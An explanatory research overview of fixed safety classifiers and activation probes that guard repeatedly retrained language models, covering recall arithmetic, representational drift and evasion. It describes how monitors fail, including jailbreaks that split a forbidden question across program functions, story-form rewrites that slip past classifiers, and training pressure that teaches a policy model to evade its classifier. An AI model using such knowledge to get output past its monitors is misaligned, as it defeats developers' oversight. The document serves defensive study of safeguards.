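# Fixed safety classifiers guarding a policy model that keeps being retrained

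## What does a fixed safety classifier do, and what changes around it?

A safety classifier is a program that scores the text going into or coming out of a language model and flags whatever the developer wants to stop, such as instructions for making a weapon. It is separate from the language model that writes the answers, which researchers often call the policy model, after the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Developers also train policy models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the training (jailbreaks), and the classifier is meant to catch some of what gets through. A developer may fine-tune the policy model many times, compress it or swap it for a larger one, while the classifier keeps the weights and threshold it had at launch. Such a classifier is frozen, and its staleness is the performance it loses because the text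 it scores has changed.

### One exchange, from prompt to verdict

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. One classifier scores the user's prompt, such as a question about a toxin, and another scores the answer while the policy model is still writing it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier produces a new estimate of how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off at that token. If it never does, the user gets the whole answer.

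*Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that runs classifiers during text generation. In one example, the threshold was 0.5. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025, and generation went ahead. An insult scored 0.991, and the system aborted the request after one of the twenty allowed tokens.

The developer chooses the threshold, usually by running the classifier on ordinary traffic and finding the level at which it flags a tolerable share. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to the 2025 design, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and a chatbot.

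Large deployments often put two classifiers in a row. The first scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to the second, which uses more computation and makes the decision. The first can flag exchanges on weak evidence, since a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal. But exchanges that the first classifier passes never reach the second, so the pair can't catch anything the first misses, including harmful exchanges it misses because the policy model has changed since the classifier was trained.

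After a flag, the conversation can also continue with a different model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user it had done so, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. By August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

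### What the classifier reads

Text classifiers read only words. Most are language models, smaller than the policy model, that a developer has fine-tuned to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. Some read the prompt, some the answer, and some both. Reading both helps when the prompt sets up a code. For example, a page about "food flavorings" looks innocent unless the classifier also sees that the user asked for chemical reagents under that name. Running a second language model adds computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25%. However, a text classifier can run beside any policy model.

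An activation probe works from the inside. As the policy model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe takes that list, *x*, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and squashes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), with a flag if the score exceeds the threshold τ.

To train the probe, a developer collects activations for prompts labeled harmful or harmless and adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores match the labels. The weights *w* define a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far along that direction a prompt's activations lie. Since the policy model has already computed *x*, the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help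 with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Unlike a text classifier, however, a probe is tied to the policy model's weights. The direction *w* is meaningful only for the version of the model that supplied the training activations, and changing that model's weights can change *x* even when the prompt stays the same.

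An LLM judge is a language model that gets a written instruction instead of special training. Kramár and colleagues attached each conversation to a fixed detection prompt and took the verdict from the model's reply, so their judge had no threshold to set. They note that a judge as capable as the policy model could double the cost of serving it. To reduce this cost, they used the probe for clear cases and called the judge only for the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total.

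Some judges share their weights with the policy model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude replies with a safety assessment of the conversation so far. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, while wrongly flagging 1%. Freezing this kind of judge would also mean freezing the policy model. Zhang and colleagues count that as an advantage, because the assessments improve as the models do. But an update that damages the model's judgement could also damage its monitor.

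### How the policy model changes

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make a set of example answers more likely. The test update in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) is typical of a small safety patch. It trained the model on BeaverTails, a public dataset of safe and unsafe exchanges. The model learned to reproduce the original response in the safe exchanges and to give a brief refusal in the unsafe ones.

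In reinforcement learning, the policy model writes its own answers rather than learning from example answers. A reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward doesn't specify the wording, the model's style can change in ways nobody chose.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, can do either kind of training with fewer computing resources. It leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA adjusts about 131,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million. An operator can keep the correction as a separate adapter or merge it into *W*.

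Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, typically eight or four instead of sixteen, to save memory and money. It adds no new training goal. The rounding slightly changes every computation, but the quantized model is meant to behave like the original. QLoRA combines quantization with adapters by training an adapter on top of a model that already has four-bit weights.

The most drastic change is replacing the policy model with a larger one. A text classifier still runs after the replacement, whether or not it is still accurate, but a probe usually can't, because the new model's activations no longer match the length of *w*. The developer then has to train a new probe. Stale probes are therefore mostly a problem when the developer updates the same model, since the old probe still runs and returns a number.

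### Why the classifier stays as it was

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, describes an "implicit contract" under which the monitor stays fixed while the model changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) describes the same assumption, that a classifier trained on version *t* of a model should keep working on version *t* + 1. The assumption is sometimes explicit for text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares one classifier guarding Claude Opus 4 with others guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Cunningham and colleagues did not expect the mismatch to matter much because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifier. That is a reasonable reading of jailbreak tests, but it leaves open what happens after a long run of fine-tuning.

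Validation is the slow part of making a substantial change to a classifier. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), producing a new classifier in response to a jailbreak takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one or two hours, although putting it into production can take days. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 states that the company generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant change to its classifiers, paying outsiders to break the new version. A classifier that has passed such a test has a record of withstanding attacks that its replacement lacks.

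Labels also cost money, because harmful exchanges are a tiny part of real traffic and telling a dangerous answer from a useless one may take a specialist. Anthropic's developers avoid much of this expense by having language models write the training examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts from the Claude 3.5 models. Synthetic examples are cheap, but they reproduce patterns typical of the models that wrote them, and those models also go out of date.

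Often one team trains the policy model and another looks after the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues, for example, worked as Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. There are good engineering reasons for this split. Cunningham and colleagues point out that training the policy model to do its own classification risks side effects on its performance, makes the system harder to patch and complicates an already complex training process. But if each team can release on its own schedule, checking the classifier and policy model together may be neither team's job. This gap in responsibility is wider for a business that downloads a ready-made text classifier and pairs it with a model it has fine-tuned itself.

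Some developers update the classifier too. Anthropic's bug bounties between April and September 2026 covered three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In 2025 the company committed to reviewing its safeguards before deploying a model with significantly different capabilities. Before launching Fable 5, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, but a smaller company may not have staff to move.

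### Recall, false alarms and rare events

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items it doesn't flag. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Because harmful items are so rare, recall and the false-positive rate describe the classifier's performance poorly until they are converted to counts.

If a model produces 1,000,000 outputs and 100 of them are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall flags 95 of the harmful ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless outputs, so roughly one flag in twelve is correct. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags about 10,000 harmless outputs, and only about one flag in a hundred is correct. If the system blocks whatever it flags, it then blocks about 10,000 harmless outputs to stop 95 harmful ones.

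This is why developers care about tenths of a percentage point. The first Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that their successor wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. At that rate, the example would have about 500 false flags. However, a low refusal rate doesn't show that recall is good. If recall in the example fell from 95% to 50%, the total number of flags would fall from about 1,095 to 1,050, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation in traffic.

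A classifier's operating point is its recall and false-positive rate at the deployed threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers use AUROC to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC can greatly overstate how well a classifier will work in deployment. It equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but a deployed system may have to operate below 0.1%, which is only a thousandth of that range. A classifier could miss every harmful item at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and still have an AUROC of 0.999. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore replaced the ordinary measure with a version on a logarithmic scale, covering false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. AUROC also doesn't detect threshold drift. If an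 update lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but recall at the frozen threshold falls.

### Three causes of failure

The first cause is drift from training that doesn't involve the classifier. For example, when a developer fine-tunes the policy model on legal documents or trains it to write shorter answers, its text or activations move away from the examples the classifier was trained on. This training doesn't favour misses over false alarms, so either can occur, and some updates may do no harm.

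Selection pressure arises whenever training makes the next policy model more likely to produce outputs that the classifier passes, for instance because the reward function subtracts points for a flag, or because the developer deletes flagged answers from the fine-tuning data. Suppose that of the 100 harmful outputs in the example, 95 are blunt and the classifier catches them all, while 5 are oblique and it misses them. Training that removes only the blunt ones makes the model safer, but the classifier misses all 5 harmful outputs that remain, so its recall is zero. If something else in the reward still favours the harmful behaviour, the oblique outputs may then become more common. Researchers call it evasion when the classifier's score falls while the unwanted behaviour continues, whether or not the model intends it.

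The third cause is people, who can defeat a classifier even when the policy model hasn't changed. They try one prompt after another, note which ones get through and share them. One method that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe splits a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and has the policy model reassemble it.

Model updates can also make human attacks more effective. Disguises of this sort tend to make the policy model worse at its task. In tests on Claude Opus 4, two of them cut its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. A more capable successor might lose less accuracy, in which case an attack that used to produce garbled answers would start producing good ones, even if the attack and the classifier stayed the same.

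## Does a classifier that reads only text go stale when the model is fine-tuned or scaled up?

A fixed text classifier can go stale when the policy model is retrained, because its recall depends on what the policy model writes. It is less clear how often this happens or how much recall drops. Researchers have run safety classifiers on the outputs of many different models, but they have rarely tested one fixed classifier on successive versions of the same model.

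### Recall is an average over kinds of harm

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmful answers that take the form of plain instructions (kind A) and 40% of those that take the form of fiction (kind B). Its overall recall is an average, weighted by how common each kind is:

*R* = Σₖ *s*ₖ × *r*ₖ

Here *s*ₖ is the share of harmful outputs that belong to kind *k*, and *r*ₖ is the classifier's recall on that kind. With 90% plain instructions and 10% fiction, *R* is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. If an update to the policy model changes the mix to an even split, *R* falls to 67.5%, even though the classifier's recall on each kind is unchanged.

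Recall on a single kind of harmful output can also fall, for instance if the new model writes the same instructions in a style that was rare in the classifier's training data. The false-positive rate is likewise an average over kinds of harmless output, so it can change in the same ways.

Lower recall doesn't always mean that more harm gets through. Suppose the model produces 900 harmful answers as plain instructions and 100 as fiction, and the classifier misses 45 of the plain instructions and 60 of the fiction, or 105 in total. If safety training then removes 800 of the plain instructions and none of the fiction, recall drops to 67.5%, but misses also fall, to 65. If the updated model instead still produces 1,000 harmful answers, half of them fiction, the classifier misses 325. Recall is the same after both updates, so a developer also needs to estimate how much harmful output the model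 produces.

Safety training would probably remove the easy cases first, since the policy model and the classifier often learn from similar examples. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tests Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. Without extra training, it flagged about 5% of one set of 105 harmful requests that the policy model had answered. Its average recall on 24 outside benchmarks was 30%. A benchmark full of requests that the policy model would refuse anyway can therefore greatly overstate what the classifier adds.

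Models also differ in which prompts they still answer harmfully. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave the same 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. At least one model answered harmfully on 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so on only 18. On another 43, only the three Gemma models all answered harmfully. A developer who swaps one of these models for another therefore changes which outputs the classifier has to catch, even if users' prompts stay the same. Larger models did not consistently give fewer harmful answers. The larger Llama and Qwen models gave fewer than the smaller ones, but the largest Gemma model had the highest rate of all seven, at 6.2%.

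### What fine-tuning and scale change

Style is the easiest thing for an update to change by accident. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals, but three of the four safety classifiers tested missed more harmful answers in story form. The miss rate rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier, from 50% to 70% for Google's ShieldGemma, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 changed little, with its miss rate falling from 4% to 2% and its false-positive rate rising from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made little difference to any of the classifiers. With only 50 harmful answers, each miss changes the rate by two percentage points, so the small changes mean little, but the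 HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses are a real effect.

A classifier can also learn the style of the models that wrote its training examples. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a 0.8-billion-parameter classifier that scores an answer token by token. In one early training set, the safe and unsafe answers to each prompt came from different models. After training on it, the classifier handled 88% of held-out pairs correctly, up from 13.9%, but its average score on six public benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the classifier learning to tell the two models apart, which doesn't help when a different model writes the answers.

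The position of the harm within an answer also matters. In HaloGuard's first large training set, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, because models with weak safety training tend to comply immediately. The resulting classifier mostly judged the prompt. Given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, it flagged both in 46% of pairs and neither in 40%. A policy model that has learned to open with caveats before giving a procedure would produce the kind of answer that such training data lacks.

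An answer can be too long or too short for a classifier to check fully. HaloGuard trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, it scores one window at the start and one at the end, so it doesn't score the middle of an answer longer than about twice that length. The multilingual version flags an answer only after three high-scoring tokens in a row, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

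Fine-tuning for a new market changes the language of the output. On a benchmark with the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages, the multilingual HaloGuard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. By the formula above, its recall would be 95.4% if all the harmful output were in English and 86.6% if half were in English and half in Hindi.

Larger models can also give answers that take an expert to judge. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports classifiers' recall on harmful financial, legal and medical answers, with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. The original Llama Guard caught 57% of the financial answers, 36% of the legal ones and 12% of the medical ones. MD-Judge, another classifier, caught 78%, 58% and 34%, respectively. If a more capable policy model shifts harmful output from generic advice towards clinical detail, these classifiers will miss more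 of it. This is an inference, since the benchmark doesn't compare a smaller policy model with a larger one.

### Agents and harm in many steps

The largest change in recent models is the shift from writing prose to taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and calling other software. HaloGuard's scope excludes tool calls and the policy model's reasoning unless they appear in the text of the answer. Other classifiers may take such material as text input without having learned what makes it dangerous. For example, a command to delete a directory can be routine maintenance or sabotage, depending on what came before it.

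In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 tasks in which each step looks legitimate but the steps together do harm. In a typical task, an agent must inspect files, find a fault and fill in a missing value, and the only value that works does something harmful. The researchers gave four off-the-shelf classifiers the first step of each task description, then added the remaining steps. No classifier flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. With all the steps in view, Llama Guard 3 did best, flagging 27.0%. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, flagged 16.6% with 0.6 billion parameters, 15.3% with 4 billion and 16.2% with 8 billion. The larger versions did no better than the smallest, and Feng and colleagues attribute the classifiers' weakness to the training data.

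These classifiers saw only the descriptions, not the agents' commands or the results, so the test measures how well a classifier can foresee harm. A classifier that read the actions might do better. The test doesn't measure staleness, because there is no earlier policy model on which the same classifiers did well. It does give a low value of *r*ₖ for a kind of harm whose share grows when a developer turns a chatbot into an agent.

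A constant score for a classifier that reads only task descriptions can mislead, because its verdicts and measured recall stay the same even when a model upgrade changes how often the agent does harm. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 carried out the harmful objective in 24.6% of tasks, and its successor Kimi-K2.5 did so in 78.3%. In another agent framework, OpenClaw, the same upgrade reduced the rate from 71.1% to 50.0%.

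### Poor scores that aren't staleness

A classifier can do badly on a new model's outputs for reasons unrelated to the model being new. The seven-model corpus, which contains 41,944 prompt-answer pairs, is a good example. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, decided whether each answer complied with a malicious request, and two people checked a sample of 1,050. Mishra and colleagues ran five off-the-shelf classifiers on the test portion. The classifiers' precision, the share of flags that are correct, ranged from 5% to 50%.

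This is partly because several of the classifiers were built to flag dangerous prompts or attempts to hijack a model's instructions rather than harmful answers, so they flagged many exchanges in which the policy model had safely refused. Only 3.56% of the test pairs were harmful, so even a low false-positive rate could make precision low. WildGuard, the most precise of the five, caught 73.5% of the harmful answers with a precision of 50.1%. About half its flags were therefore wrong, although these figures imply a false-positive rate of only about 2.7%. Llama Guard 3 caught 44.6% with a precision of 17.4%, which implies a false-positive rate of nearly 8%.

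Fine-tuning on the corpus raised Llama Guard 3's precision to 74.9% and its recall to 87.6%, so the classifier evidently had the capacity for the task. But the fine-tuning taught it both the corpus's definition of harm and the seven models' ways of writing, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the original problem came from unfamiliarity with the definition and how much from unfamiliarity with the writing.

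HaloGuard's results by benchmark raise a similar difficulty. It used the same weights and the same decision rule throughout:

| Benchmark | Answers | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest-Response | 446 | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 7.9% | 27.0% |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 21.1% | 17.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 30.1% | 4.9% |

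The spread is wide enough that a change in the mix alone could raise the miss rate from 6% to 30%. Some of the spread comes from the labels, though. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, they judged 67% to be real mistakes. They traced 19% to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18% to disagreements over policy, with some errors counted under two causes. A developer's policy may allow content that a benchmark labels harmful, such as an insult.

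Staleness is a drop in the classifier's score over time, whereas a mismatch of definitions lowers the score from the first day. To measure staleness, a researcher would give the same prompts to two versions of a policy model, label both sets of answers by the same rule, and run the frozen classifier on both with its threshold unchanged. The mismatch would affect both scores, so subtracting one from the other would largely cancel it out. None of the tests above has that design.

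### Fixed classifiers on different models

Comparisons across different policy models come closer to testing this. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine classifiers on ten models' answers to jailbreak prompts and computed a separate F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for each model's answers. Llama Guard 3 ranged from 60.0 on answers from Llama 2 to 91.2 on answers from Starling. One version of Nvidia's Aegis-Guard ranged from 31.2 to 89.3, while WildGuard stayed between 80.0 and 94.5.

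Liu and colleagues suggest that classifiers generalise poorly when trained on a single model's answers. This fits the difference between Aegis-Guard, whose training answers came from Mistral, and WildGuard, whose answers came from a more varied set of models. But it doesn't explain why the Llama Guard models, which were trained on Llama answers, did so badly on Llama 2. A likelier reason is that F1 depends on how common harmful answers are. A classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has an F1 of 90 if half the answers are harmful and 64 if a tenth are. Llama 2 had heavy safety training, so its subset may contain few harmful answers, in which case some of the apparent variation between models would be an effect of the measure.

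Text from the same model can be hard for one classifier and easier for another, so a developer can't infer from one classifier's results how another will perform on a new policy model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested how often a classifier changes its verdict on an answer when retrieved documents are added to the context, using answers from eight models to the same 6,795 queries. Llama Guard 2 and 4 changed their verdicts least often on answers from one Gemma model, but GPT-oss-20B changed its verdicts most often on that model's answers.

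The evidence doesn't show that classifiers become less accurate as the policy model gets larger. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from models of 1, 8, 27 and 32 billion parameters, and the judges did slightly worse on the smaller models. On answers to undisguised harmful prompts, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. These accuracies are low partly because the human labellers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals, but the ordering is still informative. Small models often give muddled, partly compliant answers, and a clear harmful answer may be easier to recognise. Classifiers could still do worse on larger models when the answers are too technical for them, which these tests did not isolate.

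A classifier's size matters surprisingly little on standard benchmarks. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, report that a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters scored within 1.7 points of the best of six rivals on prompts and had the second-best average on answers, though the rivals had 7 to 27 billion parameters. HaloGuard averaged 83.6 on answers, matching the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard to one decimal place. But most of these benchmarks consist of short exchanges on familiar subjects, and a small classifier that does well on them may still lack the knowledge to judge a page of medicinal chemistry. Size may also matter more when training rewards the policy model for getting past its classifier.

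### One detector on successive versions

Few studies have tested one fixed safety classifier on successive versions of the same model, partly because of the benchmarks available. All 1,300 answers in the output portion of *BELLS-O* (2026), for instance, came from a single fine-tuned Llama 2 model, so the benchmark can be used to rank classifiers but not to measure how well they work on a later model.

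The closest substitute comes from detectors of AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. They trained small text classifiers to tell the rewrites from the originals and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. A classifier typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites when it was tested on the same model version it was trained on.

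A classifier trained on GPT-4 and then frozen caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onward, while one trained on Qwen2.5 and frozen still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained classifiers on all of a vendor's earlier versions and tested them on the next. Recall stayed above 85% for 18 of 20 new versions but fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models with the largest changes in vocabulary from their predecessors. The losses came suddenly at particular releases, with little sign of them in the results for earlier releases.

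Other work on AI-text detection supports the idea that similarity to the training data matters more than age. In *M4* (2023), a detector trained on ChatGPT's output from March 2023 still worked on output from that September. In *WaveDetect* (2026), one detector's AUROC varied by 0.55 across successive versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, while another's varied by 0.03. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that detectors flagged 45% of texts lightly polished by Llama 2, against 25% to 32% for newer models, which looks like decay over time. But in *LLMTrace* (2025), newer models were, if anything, easier to detect, most plausibly because the detector's training data contained few examples from the older ones.

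The pattern of these results probably applies to safety classifiers more than the numbers do. A detector of AI writing can use only style, which a new model changes more than anything else. A safety classifier can also use content, since instructions for a poison have to name the ingredients whoever writes them. Eiras and colleagues tested story rewrites that changed the style completely, and miss rates rose by at most 24 percentage points, far less than the fall from nearly 100% recall to under 1%.

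Comparisons between unrelated models can overstate or understate how much an update to one model would hurt a classifier. Llama 2 and Starling differ in safety training and phrasing far more than a model differs from itself after a light fine-tune, so comparing them may exaggerate the effect of a small update. But nobody trained those models against the classifiers in the test, so the results leave out selection pressure, which could make a long run of reinforcement learning hurt a classifier much more than a change of model family would.

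### The case for keeping the same classifier

The main practical argument for text classifiers is that they work with any policy model. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends WildGuard when the developer can't inspect or retrain the model being protected, because the same classifier can be attached to different applications. A business that rents its policy model through an API is in that position, since it can't probe the model's activations.

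Some evidence suggests that accuracy can also survive such a change. Llama Guard 3 stayed accurate on all three restyled datasets, and WildGuard's scores varied much less across ten policy models than those of classifiers with narrower training. HaloGuard's developers used several models to write their first training set, aiming for similar consistency. A classifier that reads only the user's prompt is even less affected, because fine-tuning the policy model doesn't change how users write, at least until they notice what the new model can do. However, such a classifier can't tell whether the model refused or gave a harmful answer.

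Cunningham and colleagues expected a classifier to transfer between two Claude models. That expectation is therefore reasonable when the models do similar work in similar language. It is much less reliable when the update adds tools, a new language or expert knowledge that the classifier's training examples never covered.

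## Why do probes of a model's internal activations go stale after fine-tuning?

An activation probe goes stale because fine-tuning changes the model's activations while the probe's weights stay the same. In most cases researchers have checked, the fine-tuned model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but along a different direction from the one the probe measures. Researchers call this representational drift. A developer can often correct for it without new labels, which would be impossible if fine-tuning had erased the difference.

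### How an update changes the score

A linear probe computes a score *w* · *x* + *b* before squashing it into a probability. If fine-tuning changes a prompt's activations from *x* to *x* + Δ, the score changes by *w* · Δ. Only the part of Δ that lies along *w* affects the score, so activations can move a long way at right angles to *w* without changing it.

A uniform shift along *w* upsets only the threshold, but if harmful prompts move towards harmless ones, the two groups overlap and AUROC falls.

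Suppose a model had only two activations per prompt. Harmless prompts cluster around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (2, 0), and the probe has *w* = (1, 0), so it uses only the first number. One update moves the harmful cluster to (0, 2). The old probe can no longer separate the groups, but a probe that uses the second number can. Another update moves the harmful cluster to (0, 0), on top of the harmless one, so no probe can separate them. The old probe's AUROC is 0.5 after either update, so we can't tell from its failure alone whether the signal moved or disappeared.

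Refitting the probe does. A researcher runs labelled prompts through the updated model, trains a new probe on the new activations and works out how much of the lost AUROC it recovers:

recovery = (refitted − frozen) / (original − frozen)

If the probe's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and a refitted probe reaches 0.94, refitting has recovered 93% of the loss. Recovery near 100% means the signal survived, while recovery near zero means it is gone, or at least that a linear probe can no longer detect it.

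However, a refitted probe may rely on different cues from the old one, including cues in the prompt's wording, which an update doesn't change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes with a classifier that read only the text. On XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 and the probes had 0.88 to 0.93. On a second set of prompts, the text classifier had 0.64 and the probes had 0.67 to 0.84, so the weakest probe was only slightly better than the text classifier. High recovery after refitting therefore shows that a developer can build a working probe for the updated model, but it is weaker evidence that the model's representation of harm is intact.

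A moderate rotation may reduce a probe's performance only slightly. If the two groups form round clouds of equal spread, rotating the direction between them by θ multiplies the separation along the old probe's direction by cos θ. Tsatsos converts separation to AUROC with the formula AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to *d* = 2.33. A 30° rotation reduces *d* to 2.01 and AUROC to 0.92, while a 60° rotation reduces AUROC to 0.79. A large loss therefore suggests either a large rotation or clouds that are far from round, so that the old direction now picks up variation the probe had learned to avoid.

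### Frozen probes on updated models

Duan ran the largest test of frozen probes so far, covering four tasks on two open models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Some probes detected harmful prompts, and others detected personal information. The "refusal" probes separated the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe ones that resemble them, and the "high-stakes" probes separated serious situations from trivial ones in synthetic text.

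Duan then applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on safety and refusals, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Another three were the same adapters merged into the model's weights, and the last was a QLoRA safety adapter. For each combination of model, task and update, Duan tested six layers, with five probes per layer trained on different subsamples of the data. That would make 2,880 combinations, or cells, but three quantized formats were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520.

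Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a loss of at least 0.05 AUROC and an operational failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
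| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across the quantized models, 1.9% of cells had large drops. Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, and apparently it also keeps the activations close to where they were. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the operator serves the adapter.

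The QLoRA and LoRA results aren't directly comparable, because the QLoRA adapter was trained only on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of data. QLoRA may look worse because safety data does more damage. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that adapters trained on safety data hurt a frozen probe more than one trained on the same amount of general data, though this is based on only one training run for each.

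The frequency of large drops also depended on the monitoring task, though less than on whether the update was quantization or fine-tuning. Including quantized models, large drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Only 16 of the 768 large drops came from quantization, so among fine-tuned models alone, at least 344 of the 420 personal-information cells (82%) had a large drop. Duan suggests that a narrow feature such as a phone number may occupy a direction in which activations vary little, so fine-tuning easily displaces it. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model on text containing personal information.

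AUROC understates how much some of these losses would matter in deployment. For harmful prompts, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

The 2,520 cells are not all independent tests. Merging an adapter doesn't change its learned weights, so all the fine-tuning results come from four adapters per model, or eight training runs in total. Duan's 95% confidence interval for the rate of large drops under LoRA, 40% to 47%, treats the cells as independent and so understates the uncertainty about a new adapter. In a smaller check, Duan trained safety adapters with three random seeds, and the median AUROC changes differed by at most 0.024. An unusual training run is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the check didn't test other training data.

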